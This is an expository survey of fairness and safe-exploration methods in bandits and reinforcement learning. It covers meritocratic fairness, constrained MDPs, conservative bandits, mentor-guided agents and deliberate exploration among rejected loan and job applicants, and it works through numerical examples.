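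This result doesn't contradict the k³ bound, since Zhang and Wang keep the number of arms fixed and ask how regret grows with time. The result also depends heavily on their third assumption, which guarantees a steady supply of informative data about every arm. A bank wouldn't have that supply if one group never contained its best applicant. Another of their theorems shows that an attacker who tampers slightly with the reward data can make the algorithm treat near-equal arms unequally for a very long time without changing the order of its regret. A decision-maker therefore can't monitor fairness by watching its earnings. Their experiments support the theory on simulated data and on a wine-quality dataset with simulated rewards.

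### Merit when decisions have long-term effects

In all these models, the bank's decisions leave future applicants unchanged. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017) drop that assumption in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, which shares its title with Reuel and Ma's later survey. They measure an action's merit by its long-term value Q*(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A fair algorithm may give one action a higher probability than another only if the first has a higher Q*.

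Judging actions by immediate reward would rule out sensible investments. Jabbari and colleagues give the example of a firm that recruits from unfamiliar backgrounds. The firm may lose some productivity at first but end up with a stronger pool of applicants. Under the Q* definition, the firm may favour such recruits if the long-term gain is real, but it must first be confident of that gain.

Their lower bound shows how long this can take. It uses a row of n states with two actions, left and right. Right moves the learner one state along, and left sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. If the last state also gives 0.5, the two actions are equally good everywhere, and fairness requires choosing them with equal probability. The learner can't rule this out until it reaches the last state, so it has to choose that way until then.

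The learner reaches the end only when the coin comes up right n − 1 times in a row. If Eₘ is the average number of steps needed to get m rights in a row, then Eₘ = 2Eₘ₋₁ + 2, because each attempt at the final step fails half the time and the learner has to start again. Getting from state 1 to state n therefore takes 2ⁿ − 2 steps on average.

| States in the row | Steps if the learner always goes right | Average steps under exact fairness | Average steps if the learner may choose right 55% of the time |
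|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,022 | about 480 |
| 20 | 19 | 1,048,574 | about 190,000 |

If only one of k actions leads onward, the time grows as kⁿ. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms come close to the best policy in a number of steps polynomial in n.

The theorem covers the worst case, and this example is so severe because of the reset. If moving left took the learner back one state instead of all the way, a coin-tossing learner would need an average of 90 steps for 10 states and 380 for 20. A single loan or hire rarely wipes out all earlier progress, so fairness may slow learning for real lenders and employers far less than the exponential bound suggests, though the theorem doesn't establish by how much.

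### Two relaxations and Fair-E³

Jabbari and colleagues try two weaker versions of the rule. One, approximate-choice fairness, allows the probability of choosing a worse action to exceed that of choosing a better one by at most α. With α = 0.1, shown in the last column of the table, the learner can choose right 55% of the time and left 45%. It reaches the end sooner, but the time still grows exponentially with the number of states.

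Approximate-action fairness relaxes the comparison of merit by letting the learner favour one action over another unless the favoured action's Q* is lower by more than α. This helps because discounting shrinks distant rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away keeps only 0.5% of its value. Near the start of a long row, left and right therefore have almost the same Q*, and the learner is allowed to simply go right.

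Their algorithm for this version, Fair-E³, adapts the earlier E³ algorithm. When it reaches a state it doesn't know well, it takes a run of uniformly random actions. After enough such runs from a state, it can estimate the long-term value of every action there, and the state counts as known. In known states, it discards any action whose estimated value falls too far below the best. Using only the remaining actions, it computes one plan for reaching unknown states and another for earning reward. It follows the exploration plan if that plan has a good enough chance of reaching an unknown state soon, and otherwise follows the reward plan.

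The number of steps Fair-E³ needs is polynomial in the number of states, but it contains the factor k^(1/(1−γ)), where k is the number of actions and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the learner looks. To judge an action fairly, Fair-E³ has to learn from random play what would happen under good play. With two actions, ten random choices have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching a particular ten-step plan. Jabbari and colleagues prove that every algorithm with this kind of fairness needs a number of steps exponential in 1/(1 − γ).

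Jabbari and colleagues treat γ as a constant, which makes this factor look modest. With two actions, it is 1,024 at γ = 0.9, but about a million at 0.95 and 10³⁰ at 0.99. The discount applies to each decision, so a bank that values next year's profit at 95% of this year's and revises its policy monthly has a γ of about 0.996, which gives a 71-digit factor. The guarantee is therefore weakest for decision-makers who look far ahead, even though long-term effects were the reason for moving to MDPs. Jabbari and colleagues leave open whether another meaningful definition of fairness would allow learning in polynomial time, and later researchers have tried constraints on group averages instead.

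### What the rule permits

A bank that chose every borrower by lottery would satisfy meritocratic fairness, because the rule forbids favouring the worse applicant but does not require favouring the better one. Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge that this allows what they call conditional discrimination. For example, a bank choosing between one applicant from group A and one from group B could pick A's applicant whenever that person is better and toss a coin whenever B's applicant is better. If each group has the better applicant half the time, group A gets 75% of the loans.

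They reply that the rule is a minimum that any fair process should meet. This makes the lower bounds more striking, since even such a weak requirement can cause large losses. They concede that it also makes the algorithms less impressive. The bank's own interest offers some protection, because it loses money by tossing a coin when B's applicant is better, but a prejudiced bank could choose to accept that loss.

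Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, object that the rule also allows a slightly better group to win every time. In their example, one arm always pays 1, and the other pays 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The averages are 1.0 and 0.8, so the rule lets the bank always choose the first, although the second would have paid more in 40% of rounds. Their alternative, calibrated fairness, chooses each arm with a probability equal to its chance of paying the most, here 60% and 40%. This earns an average of 0.92 per round instead of 1, and the loss continues after learning ends. An algorithm also can't meet this standard exactly while it is learning, so they limit the total deviation over time. They accept that their objection no longer applies if an applicant's features remove all uncertainty about quality.

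*Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits* (2021) proposes a similar rule that rejects winner-takes-all allocation and ties each arm's share of exposure to its merit. The term "meritocratic fairness" has since become ambiguous, because *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) uses it for selection in proportion to merit.

Some evidence suggests that the public prefers proportional shares. Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked 200 Americans, and then another 1,800, to rate three ways of dividing $50,000 between two loan applicants with known repayment rates: giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate, splitting it equally, or splitting it in proportion to the rates. Meritocratic fairness allows all three. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split gives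 the applicants about $31,800 and $18,200. In the first study, participants rated the proportional split fairer than the equal split at every pair of rates, and fairer than giving everything to one person when the rates were 55% and 50% or 70% and 40%. The larger study, which also stated the applicants' race, found much the same preference. But the lender could divide the money and already knew the repayment rates, so the results provide little evidence about how to treat people while a bank is still learning.

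A deeper objection is to how these papers define merit, which is as the decision-maker's expected reward. For the bank, that is profit. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) summarises an argument by Kasy and Abebe that fairness among people of equal merit, in this sense, can reinforce existing inequality. If earlier refusals pushed some people towards expensive lenders and damaged their finances, they now have less merit, and the bank can refuse them again and still count as fair. Using Q* doesn't remove the problem, because Q* adds up the bank's future rewards and ignores benefits to applicants that earn the bank nothing.

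The follow-up paper responds that the definition is not guaranteed to correct past injustice or biased data, and that it assumes features map accurately to true quality. Tying merit to reward also has a practical advantage over an older approach, which requires similar treatment for similar people and therefore needs somebody to supply a measure of similarity. A bank can learn about repayment from its own loans. However, the rule protects people only from being passed over for someone less profitable.

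### Early and late applicants

The rule also treats early and later applicants unequally, because it compares only people available in the same round. In the three-group example, a good applicant from A has a one-in-three chance of a loan while the groups are chained, and is certain to get one once A has separated from the others. For an applicant from C, the chance falls from one in three to zero. Jabbari and colleagues leave open whether a rule could apply across time without a large loss of performance. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (2018) studies two such rules. One requires similar treatment for similar people whenever they apply. The other only forbids treating a later applicant less favourably than similar people before them, so a bank could become more generous as it learns but not stricter.

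A different response is to tolerate some violations and keep their number low. In *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020), an auditor checks each round for unfair treatment, and the number of rounds with a violation grows roughly as √T over T rounds, which would be on the order of 1,000 in a million rounds. Jabbari and colleagues had already explained why they were reluctant to allow this. They saw no way to excuse a small fraction of decisions without permitting discrimination against an equally small group. If a bank may treat 1% of applicants unfairly, and a minority makes up 1% of applicants, every unfair decision could fall on that minority.

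## The case for exploring only where safety can be certified

Meritocratic fairness limits how a bank may rank applicants while it learns, but not how much harm it may do. A bank that lends by lottery obeys the rule and may still go bankrupt. To limit harm, researchers on safe exploration argue that a learner should take an action only when its existing evidence makes a breach of some stated limit very unlikely, and should use the results to find out what else it can safely try. Most of them work on robots and control systems, so their evidence is mainly theorems, simulations and a few tests on remote-controlled race cars.

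### Keeping the limit throughout training

The standard model is the constrained MDP, in which every action has a cost as well as a reward. If J_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π over an episode and J_c(π) is its expected total cost, the learner's problem is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is a fixed budget, such as a bank's cap on default losses or on the disparity between two groups.

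A learner can reach a good solution through policies that break the limit d. Safe exploration rules this out by requiring the policy πₙ of every episode n to satisfy J_c(πₙ) ≤ d. Suppose a bank lends the same amount each quarter and caps its default losses at 5% of that amount. It loses 8% in each of the first ten quarters and 2% in each of the next ten. Its average loss is 5% and its final policy is well within the cap, but it exceeded the cap for the first two and a half years.

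Many common algorithms allow such violations. A primal-dual method, for example, trains the policy to maximise reward minus a weighted cost. It raises the weight when the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the cost falls below the limit, so the policy can repeatedly cross the limit.

In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when developers train a language model on people's judgments of its answers. The reward is helpfulness, and the constraint is a minimum level of harmlessness. Chen and colleagues want every policy that produces answers during training to meet the constraint, including the slightly altered copies of the current policy that their method runs to learn which changes are improvements.

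Their method starts from a policy that already meets the constraint with room to spare. It then maximises

J_r(π) + η log m(π),

where m(π) is the policy's margin above the harmlessness threshold and η is a small constant. The second term pushes the policy away from the threshold with a strength proportional to η/m. With η = 0.1, this factor is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 10 at a margin of 0.01. The method uses a deliberately low estimate of the margin and keeps each update small enough that the margin can't shrink by more than half.

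In a test on the small language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 43.5% of a primal-dual method's intermediate policies broke the limit, while none of the new method's did. The new method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, but the primal-dual method reached 2.94, and even its policies that met the limit averaged 2.86. A developer who runs intermediate policies only in a laboratory might therefore prefer the primal-dual method and release a policy that meets the limit. Requiring every intermediate policy to meet the limit matters when those policies can harm somebody.

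The test was also small, with only eight trained parameters, and it used scoring models instead of human raters. One term in the researchers' bound on the number of human judgments grows with the fifth power of the number of parameters, so going from 8 to 80 parameters would multiply that term by 100,000.

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, also note that a learner doesn't need safe exploration if it can train in an accurate simulator or on a very large stored dataset. A bank has no such simulator or dataset for the kinds of people it has always turned down.

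### How a certified set grows

A learner that must stay within a limit from the first step needs a way to judge an action before trying it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents such a method, SafeMDP, for a rover on unfamiliar terrain. Each location s has an unknown safety value g(s), and the rover must never enter a location where g(s) is below a threshold h. The rover knows where each move leads, and it starts in a small set of locations that its designers know to be safe.

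As the rover takes noisy measurements, it keeps a confidence interval for the safety value of every location. It gets these intervals from a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby locations tend to have similar values. The rover also knows a smoothness constant L, which means that safety values at two locations can differ by at most L times the distance between them. If l(s′) is the lower end of the interval at a safe location s′, the rover certifies a new location s when

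l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h.

Suppose h = 0, L = 2 and l(s′) = 0.6. A location 0.3 away from s′ has a safety value of at least 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 = 0, so the rover can certify every location within 0.3 of s′. If it then moves 0.3 away and finds a lower bound of 0.5 there, it can certify every location within 0.25 of its new position, but a lower bound of 0.1 would let it certify only those within 0.05.

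The rover can visit a certified location only if it can get there from its current safe set and return through certified locations. Without the return condition, it might descend into a safe hollow that it couldn't climb out of. Among the locations that pass, SafeMDP considers those where a favourable measurement would certify new locations, and sends the rover by the shortest safe path to the one with the widest confidence interval. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the rover never enters an unsafe location and eventually certifies everything that any method could certify from the same start, up to a chosen accuracy.

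This guarantee leaves out safe regions that the rover can't reach safely. Suppose the terrain is a line from 0 to 10, with a crater between 4 and 6, and the rover starts at 1. The ground from 6 to 10 may be safe and contain the most valuable samples, but the only route there crosses the crater. The rover stops a little before 4 and never observes the other side.

Safe ground can also block the rover if the ground's safety margin is too thin. With L = 2 and locations spaced 0.1 apart, the rover needs a lower bound of at least 0.2 at one location to certify the next. If a strip of ground has a true safety value of 0.15 throughout, the rover could cross it without harm, but it can never certify any location beyond the strip's edge.

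In a bandit problem, as Murali and colleagues explain, an algorithm can try any option it has certified, whatever it tried before. A bank that treats lending this way still has to extend its evidence from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. Suppose the bank breaks even at a repayment rate of 0.75, and it knows that the rate changes by at most 0.002 per credit-score point. If its lower bound on the repayment rate is 0.81 for applicants with a score of 700, it can certify scores down to 670. The bank can't measure how far an applicant with no credit score is from other applicants, so this rule never certifies them, however reliable they may be.

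### Exploring on a budget

Conservative bandits allow some exploration without a smoothness constant, provided the learner has a default action that performs acceptably. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new designs for its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any time. Let μ₀ be the average reward of the default design, and let μ(Iₛ) be the average reward of the design Iₛ that the company uses in round s. The constraint is

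μ(I₁) + μ(I₂) + … + μ(Iₜ) ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t for every round t,

where α is the share of the default's reward that the company is willing to lose, here 0.1.

The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the company's exploration budget. If μ₀ is 0.5, the company must average at least 0.45 per round, so each round with the default adds 0.05 to the budget. A new design might earn nothing, so the company needs a budget of 0.45, or nine rounds with the default, to try one for a single round. Once the company is confident that a new design earns at least 0.45, it can use that design without drawing on the budget.

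Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, first picks the design that could plausibly be best, as ordinary UCB does. It then calculates a pessimistic estimate of the budget after that choice and uses the default if the estimate is negative. With K alternatives and n rounds, its regret is at most of order

√(nK) + K/(αμ₀),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is the regret of an ordinary bandit algorithm, and the second is the price of the constraint. With four alternatives and μ₀ = 0.5, the second term is 80 if the company will risk 10% of its revenue and 800 if it will risk only 1%. Apart from the logarithms, this price doesn't grow with time. A simpler plan, which saves up a large budget before it explores at all, multiplies the first term by 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in the 10% case.

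Wu and colleagues prove that requiring an algorithm to meet the constraint in every round, rather than only in the last, adds little to the worst-case regret. In their simulations, though, an algorithm that had to meet the constraint only in the last round had a clear advantage because it could explore early.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the constraint to decisions that depend on features, which brings it closer to lending. The baseline could be the bank's existing policy, and the new policy's total reward must stay above a set share of what the old one would have earned from the same applicants. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) finds that the earlier paper's algorithm often follows the baseline for a very long time before it explores. One remedy it proposes is to check the constraint only at predetermined times, which gives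 the learner time to recover from bad choices.

A constraint on total reward protects the decision-maker's finances but not the people affected in any particular round. After enough profitable rounds, the bank can take an action it expects to go badly. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which the expected reward in each round must reach (1 − α) times that round's baseline. Earlier profits then can't offset a bad round, so a learner can't try an option that might earn zero. It can still learn about untried actions from the results of safe ones, because rewards are a linear function of an action's features.

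Budgets are harder to manage when actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that returning to the baseline policy in an MDP may not start rebuilding the budget immediately. For example, if a bank has damaged its borrowers' finances, its old lending policy will earn less from them than before. Rewards also vary by chance, and an allowance for this variation would have to grow roughly as √t, which would loosen the constraint over time.

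### Methods from 2026

SafeMDP assumes that the learner knows where every action leads. Real robots slip, overshoot and respond late, so newer methods learn how the system moves while learning what is safe. They keep a set of plausible models that fit the data so far, and they allow a policy only if its expected cost stays within a set limit under all of them. The worst model in the set is usually too hard to compute, so the methods replace this step with something simpler.

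Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw a finite number of random models and allow a policy only if its expected cost in every one is below the budget by a small margin. If at least one sampled model is close to the real system, a policy that is safe in all of them is also safe in the real system. If each draw has a 1% chance of being close, the learner needs 299 draws to be 95% sure of getting a close one. But that chance falls exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system. If it is 10% for one variable, it is one in a million for six, and the learner needs about three million draws. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but a run with fewer doesn't have the formal guarantee.

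To make the learner explore as well, they require each policy to visit situations where the models are still uncertain enough. When no safe policy can meet this requirement, the learner stops exploring and picks the safe policy with the highest expected reward. They prove that this policy is close to the best one the learner could reach from its starting policies through gradual safe changes. A better safe policy may exist but be separated from the starting policies by unsafe ones, like the ground beyond the crater.

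In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, this method stayed within the limit throughout training and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked safety only under the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks. On a remote-controlled race car, the method improved on its starting policy without exceeding the cost limit. However, the car used an ensemble of neural networks that the theorem doesn't cover, and the researchers ran the test only three times.

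Wendl and colleagues instead rely on a cautious policy that the designers already trust, which might come from a simulator or old data. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the total would reach the budget, the cautious policy chooses the action instead.

Suppose the budget is 10 and a car has already accumulated a cost of 6. If the pessimistic estimate for the next action and everything after it is 3, the total is 9 and the car takes the action. If the estimate is 4.5, the total is 10.5 and the cautious policy takes over. As the car gathers data, its estimates become less pessimistic and the cautious policy takes over less often.

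SOOPER also practises in simulated episodes that end whenever the cautious policy would take over. The learner is then credited with only a low estimate of the reward that policy would collect, which encourages it to find better routes that don't trigger the takeover. Wendl and colleagues prove that regret over N episodes grows roughly as √N, times a factor that depends on how hard the system is to learn, so the guarantee covers performance during training as well as the final policy. In five separate runs on a real race car, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout and ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward.

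Certification can also be slow to compute. The time to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, whose update time doesn't depend on the amount of data. On real terrain data from Mars, their method finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no safety violations, while a Gaussian-process method took 10.73 seconds and had one violation.

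Murali and colleagues also report that their method certified 1,979 safe states, nearly three times as many as the competing method. But they describe the terrain as a 40 × 40 grid, which has only 1,600 cells, so either the count or the description must be wrong. The method also needs more measurements, because it averages over nearby locations, which leaves an error that never disappears. In their tests, the estimates always had a margin of at least 0.08, however much data the rover collected. Using more measurements to save computation may suit a rover with a weak computer, but it would suit a bank badly, since a bank has ample computing power and must make a loan to get each new measurement.

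### What the learner must know in advance

All these methods start with some knowledge that the learner can't acquire safely. Yang and colleagues argue that safe exploration is almost impossible without a prior model of the environment, because the learner could find out which actions are dangerous only by taking them. They also prove that a learner can't expand its safe zone beyond what its current model allows unless data from inside the zone carry information about what lies outside it. This requires a continuity assumption, such as the one expressed by the constant L.

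Their own method alternates between finding the largest zone that is safe under every possibility its model still allows and using data from that zone to rule out possibilities. The better model allows a larger zone, which improves the model further, until neither can improve. This end point depends on the prior knowledge. In tests on classic control tasks, the method reached it within a few rounds without violating a constraint.

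Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, assume less. They need no prior model of the system's behaviour, but they still need smoothness and at least one known safe way of controlling the system. They also need to be able to reset the system, which isn't always possible. As they point out, operators can often reset a chemical reactor only in the early stages, before irreversible reactions occur. Their method therefore checks that each trial is likely to end in a state from which a reset is possible.

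The guarantees hold only if these assumptions are correct. A 95% guarantee allows for noisy measurements, but not for a wrong smoothness constant. In the earlier example, the rover certified locations up to 0.3 away because it used L = 2. If the true constant is 4, the safety value there could be as low as 0.6 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.6. The designers could choose a high L as a precaution, but the rover would then certify less ground at each step and might get stuck sooner. A bank has the same difficulty, and it may have no data on the applicants for whom its assumption matters most.

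### Irreversible harm

A learner can avoid such assumptions by exploring everything and correcting its mistakes only if it can recover from every mistake. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that it can, by studying environments in which the learner can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, ask what happens without this assumption.

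The paper shows that an agent has to try everything if it must eventually perform as well as possible from its current position in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Suppose the agent has taken some risky sequence of actions 1,000 times and decides never to do so again. It could be in an environment where the 1,001st attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. Nothing it has seen rules this out, so it has to keep trying to be sure of doing well in every such environment.

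The result follows because small risks accumulate over repeated attempts. If each attempt carries a 0.1% risk of destroying the agent, the chance that the agent has been destroyed is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 99.995% after 10,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, such an agent is either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it permanently loses the ability to cause its own destruction. They consider incapacitation a serious loss because any agent with much freedom to act in the real world could destroy itself. The theorem assumes that the agent can't earn close to the maximum reward forever, since an agent that could would have no reason to keep exploring.

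The theorem covers agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. A rover that takes L as given rules some out, and it aims only for the best policy it can reach safely, not the best policy everywhere. An agent that weighs likely losses against likely benefits may also stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, or else never gives a reward. At the start, trying the second action has an expected value of about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the familiar one, so it is worth trying. After a failed attempt at step 100, the value of another try is at most 0.46, so the agent does better to give up.

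### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose that an agent should leave exploration to a mentor, such as a pilot or a surgeon. Their agent, Mentee, normally takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs. It sometimes lets the mentor act instead, more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They prove that Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero and that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, and Mentee may end up doing better.

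The test of Mentee used a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a penalty of 30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and than three agents that explore everything, all of which eventually fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in 6.7% of steps.

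Mentee's exploration is safe only if its mentor is. Even then, when Mentee acts for itself, it may still take a disastrous action that it has wrongly judged harmless. The mentor in the test also had perfect knowledge of the traps, so it supplied the prior knowledge that other methods build into a model.

A mentor could also supervise the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better if the mentor can reliably recognise danger, because it interferes less. But they doubt that a mentor always can. People avoid many dangerous sequences of actions simply because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, and they might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed one.

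A bank could use experienced loan officers as mentors. But if the officers never approve a certain kind of applicant, Mentee can't learn from them whether those applicants would repay. It would lend to such applicants only if it already expected the loans to pay off.

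## The case for deliberately exploring among rejected applicants

A bank that lends only where it can certify a profit, or only where its loan officers already lend, may never collect data on the people it has always refused. Some researchers therefore want the bank to approve a few of those people on purpose. Kilbertus and colleagues make the main mathematical case for doing so. They argue that if an early policy wrongly rejected people, later policies that learn only from its approvals can keep rejecting them indefinitely.

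### How a hard cutoff hides its own mistakes

Most lending models lead to a deterministic policy, which makes the same decision for everyone with the same features. Suppose a bank that breaks even at a repayment rate of 0.75 has always rejected applicants with short credit histories, although 80% of them would repay. It is now choosing between two models that differ only in whether they approve these applicants. Both models earn the same profit on the bank's data, because the data contain no short-history borrowers. If the bank chooses the model that rejects them, it forgoes an average of 0.05 per short-history applicant. Collecting more data under that model won't reveal the mistake, because every new loan goes to someone with a long history.

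Kilbertus and colleagues prove more generally that whenever a deterministic policy rejects a set of people worth lending to, at least one of the models that look best on the data it collects is worse than the best policy. The bank could still pick a better model by luck.

Their second result covers repeated retraining. They call an update "non-exploring" if it never approves a type of applicant that the previous policy rejected. Suppose the bank's first policy is too strict and each of 50 updates has a 99.9% chance of being non-exploring. Then the probability that the bank still hasn't found the best policy after all 50 is at least 95%. Their example is a learning algorithm that changes its rule only when the rule makes errors on the training data. If every approved borrower repays, such an algorithm leaves its rule unchanged. Real lenders nearly always have some defaults, though, and retraining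 on those could move the cutoff in either direction, so a lender that starts out too strict could stay that way but won't necessarily.

An experiment with FICO credit scores shows how large the damage can be. Kilbertus and colleagues imagine a new bank that knows applicants' scores but not how repayment depends on them, and that breaks even if 70% of its loans are repaid. Four-fifths of its applicants are white and one-fifth are Black. The bank first lends to everyone above a starting cutoff. It then fits a logistic regression to the results and lends to anyone whose predicted probability of repayment is above 0.7. For a range of starting cutoffs between 500 and 800, the researchers sampled 10,000 scores from published distributions and tested each resulting policy on a million more.

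Starting scores of 650 or higher led to nearly useless policies. The samples were deliberately large, to rule out a shortage of data as the cause. The model had to estimate repayment rates at low scores from borrowers with high scores, and its estimates were poor. These policies also satisfied demographic parity, so an auditor who checked only approval rates would have passed them. This is presumably because a policy that treats almost everyone alike has equal approval rates across groups.

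Starting with a lower cutoff score often led to nearly optimal policies. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that lowering the cutoff doesn't really solve the problem, because any hard cutoff leaves some applicants unobserved. That seems too strong when one score ranks everybody correctly. A bank that starts below the right cutoff observes everyone worth lending to, but has more defaults. However, it would have to know how low to start, and with dozens of features there may be no single cutoff to lower.

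### Giving everyone some chance

Kilbertus and colleagues apply inverse propensity weighting to data from an exploring policy, one that gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval, to estimate

v(π) = u(π) − (λ/2)(b⁰ − b¹)²,

where u is the bank's profit, b⁰ and b¹ are the two groups' average benefits, and λ sets how heavily the bank penalises a gap between them. They prove that exploring policies can come as close as anyone likes to the best achievable value of v, using only data from an earlier exploring policy.

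The proof uses a policy that approves everyone the best policy would approve, and approves everyone else with probability 1/n. As n grows, the cost of the extra approvals shrinks towards zero. Suppose 60% of applicants would earn the bank 0.10 each on average, and the other 40% would lose it 0.25 each. The best policy earns 0.06 per applicant. Approving one in twenty of the second group costs 0.005 per applicant, or about 8% of the profit, and approving one in a hundred costs less than 2%. But at one in a hundred, the reweighted estimates are very noisy. The theorem concerns expected values and does not give the number of applicants needed.

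Kilbertus and colleagues propose a semi-logistic policy, under which a bank approves every applicant whose model score s is zero or higher and randomises only below that point. An applicant with a negative score is approved with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Kilbertus and colleagues consider it unacceptable to flip a coin for every applicant, since in a bail court this would mean releasing defendants at random. They also think it wasteful to refuse people who look likely to repay.

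| Model's score | Hard cutoff | Logistic policy | Semi-logistic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 38% | 38% |
| −2 | 0% | 12% | 12% |
| −4 | 0% | 2% | 2% |

The bank runs its policy for a while, reweights the outcomes of the approved applicants, adjusts the model to raise the estimated v, and repeats. Kilbertus and colleagues tried this on data about criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, with rearrest as the outcome and no penalty for disparity. A deterministic policy did slightly better at first, but after about 100 of the 200 rounds the exploring policies had earned more in total, net of losses. They also had consistently smaller gaps in release rates between white and other defendants. The experiment treats the recorded defendants as the whole population, although earlier court decisions had probably already filtered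 them.

Exploration doesn't always narrow the gap between groups. In one synthetic example, applicants in two separate ranges of scores are worth approving. Deterministic policies settled on a cutoff that ignored the lower range. Exploring policies found a more profitable cutoff, but the higher profit came with a larger disparity. A bank that also wants a smaller disparity has to set λ above zero and accept some loss of profit.

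### When to stop testing a group

How long should a bank go on lending to a group that looks unprofitable? Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, answers this for a group whose members the bank can't tell apart. If n is the number of loans so far and p̂ is the estimated rate, the value of being able to lend to the group is

V(n, p̂) = max{ p̂ − c + γ [ p̂ × V(after a repayment) + (1 − p̂) × V(after a default) ], 0 }.

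The discount factor γ is the weight the bank puts on the next applicant relative to the current one. The bank should lend as long as the first expression in the braces is above zero, and stop otherwise. A refusal leaves the estimate unchanged, so a bank that stops has no reason to start again.

Suppose c is 0.75 for the bank whose estimate of 50% came from six old loans, three of them repaid. On Wei's assumptions, there is about a 10% chance that the true repayment rate is above c. With γ at 0.95, the bank should stop lending at once, because even if one more loan revealed the exact rate, that knowledge would be worth only 0.13 on average, less than the 0.25 the bank would expect to lose on the loan.

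With γ at 0.999, testing is worthwhile. Suppose the bank makes up to 14 more loans, stops at the second default, and otherwise lends to the group permanently. It has only a 4% chance of completing the trial, and the trial loses about 0.8 on average. But the possibility of success is worth about 2.4, because a good group would bring in profit for a very long time.

Wei proves that the best policy starts lenient and becomes stricter as evidence accumulates. It also needs no randomness, which seems to contradict Kilbertus and colleagues. Discounting explains the difference. If the bank cares only about its average reward over an infinite future, no finite run of bad loans lowers that average, and Wei finds that the bank should always keep some chance of approving applicants. A bank that discounts the future may permanently reject people who would have been good customers. In the 14-loan trial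 above, the bank has about a 64% chance of rejecting a group whose true repayment rate is 85%.

Exploration for profit offers the least to small groups, which are also the ones the bank knows least about. A bank that values next year's profit 10% less than this year's has a γ of about 0.9999 for a group that sends it 1,000 applicants a year, and about 0.95 for a group that sends it two. Given the same evidence, it would give up on the smaller group much sooner.

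### Evidence from job applications

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025, *Review of Economic Studies*) uses 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire.

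Li and colleagues built two algorithms to choose whom to interview. The first, an ordinary prediction model, picked the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed. The second, a version of UCB, added a bonus for applicants whose features were rare in the training data. Both learned from applications made in 2016 and 2017, then chose among those from January 2018 to April 2019, updating as they went. Neither had a diversity target. The researchers also tried UCB without data on race, ethnicity or gender, and the ordinary model with a quota meant to match the applicant pool.

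| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary prediction model | 4.2% | 32% |
| UCB | 24.3% | 27% |
| UCB without race, ethnicity or gender | 14% | slightly below 27% |
| Ordinary model with a quota | about 19% | about 10% |

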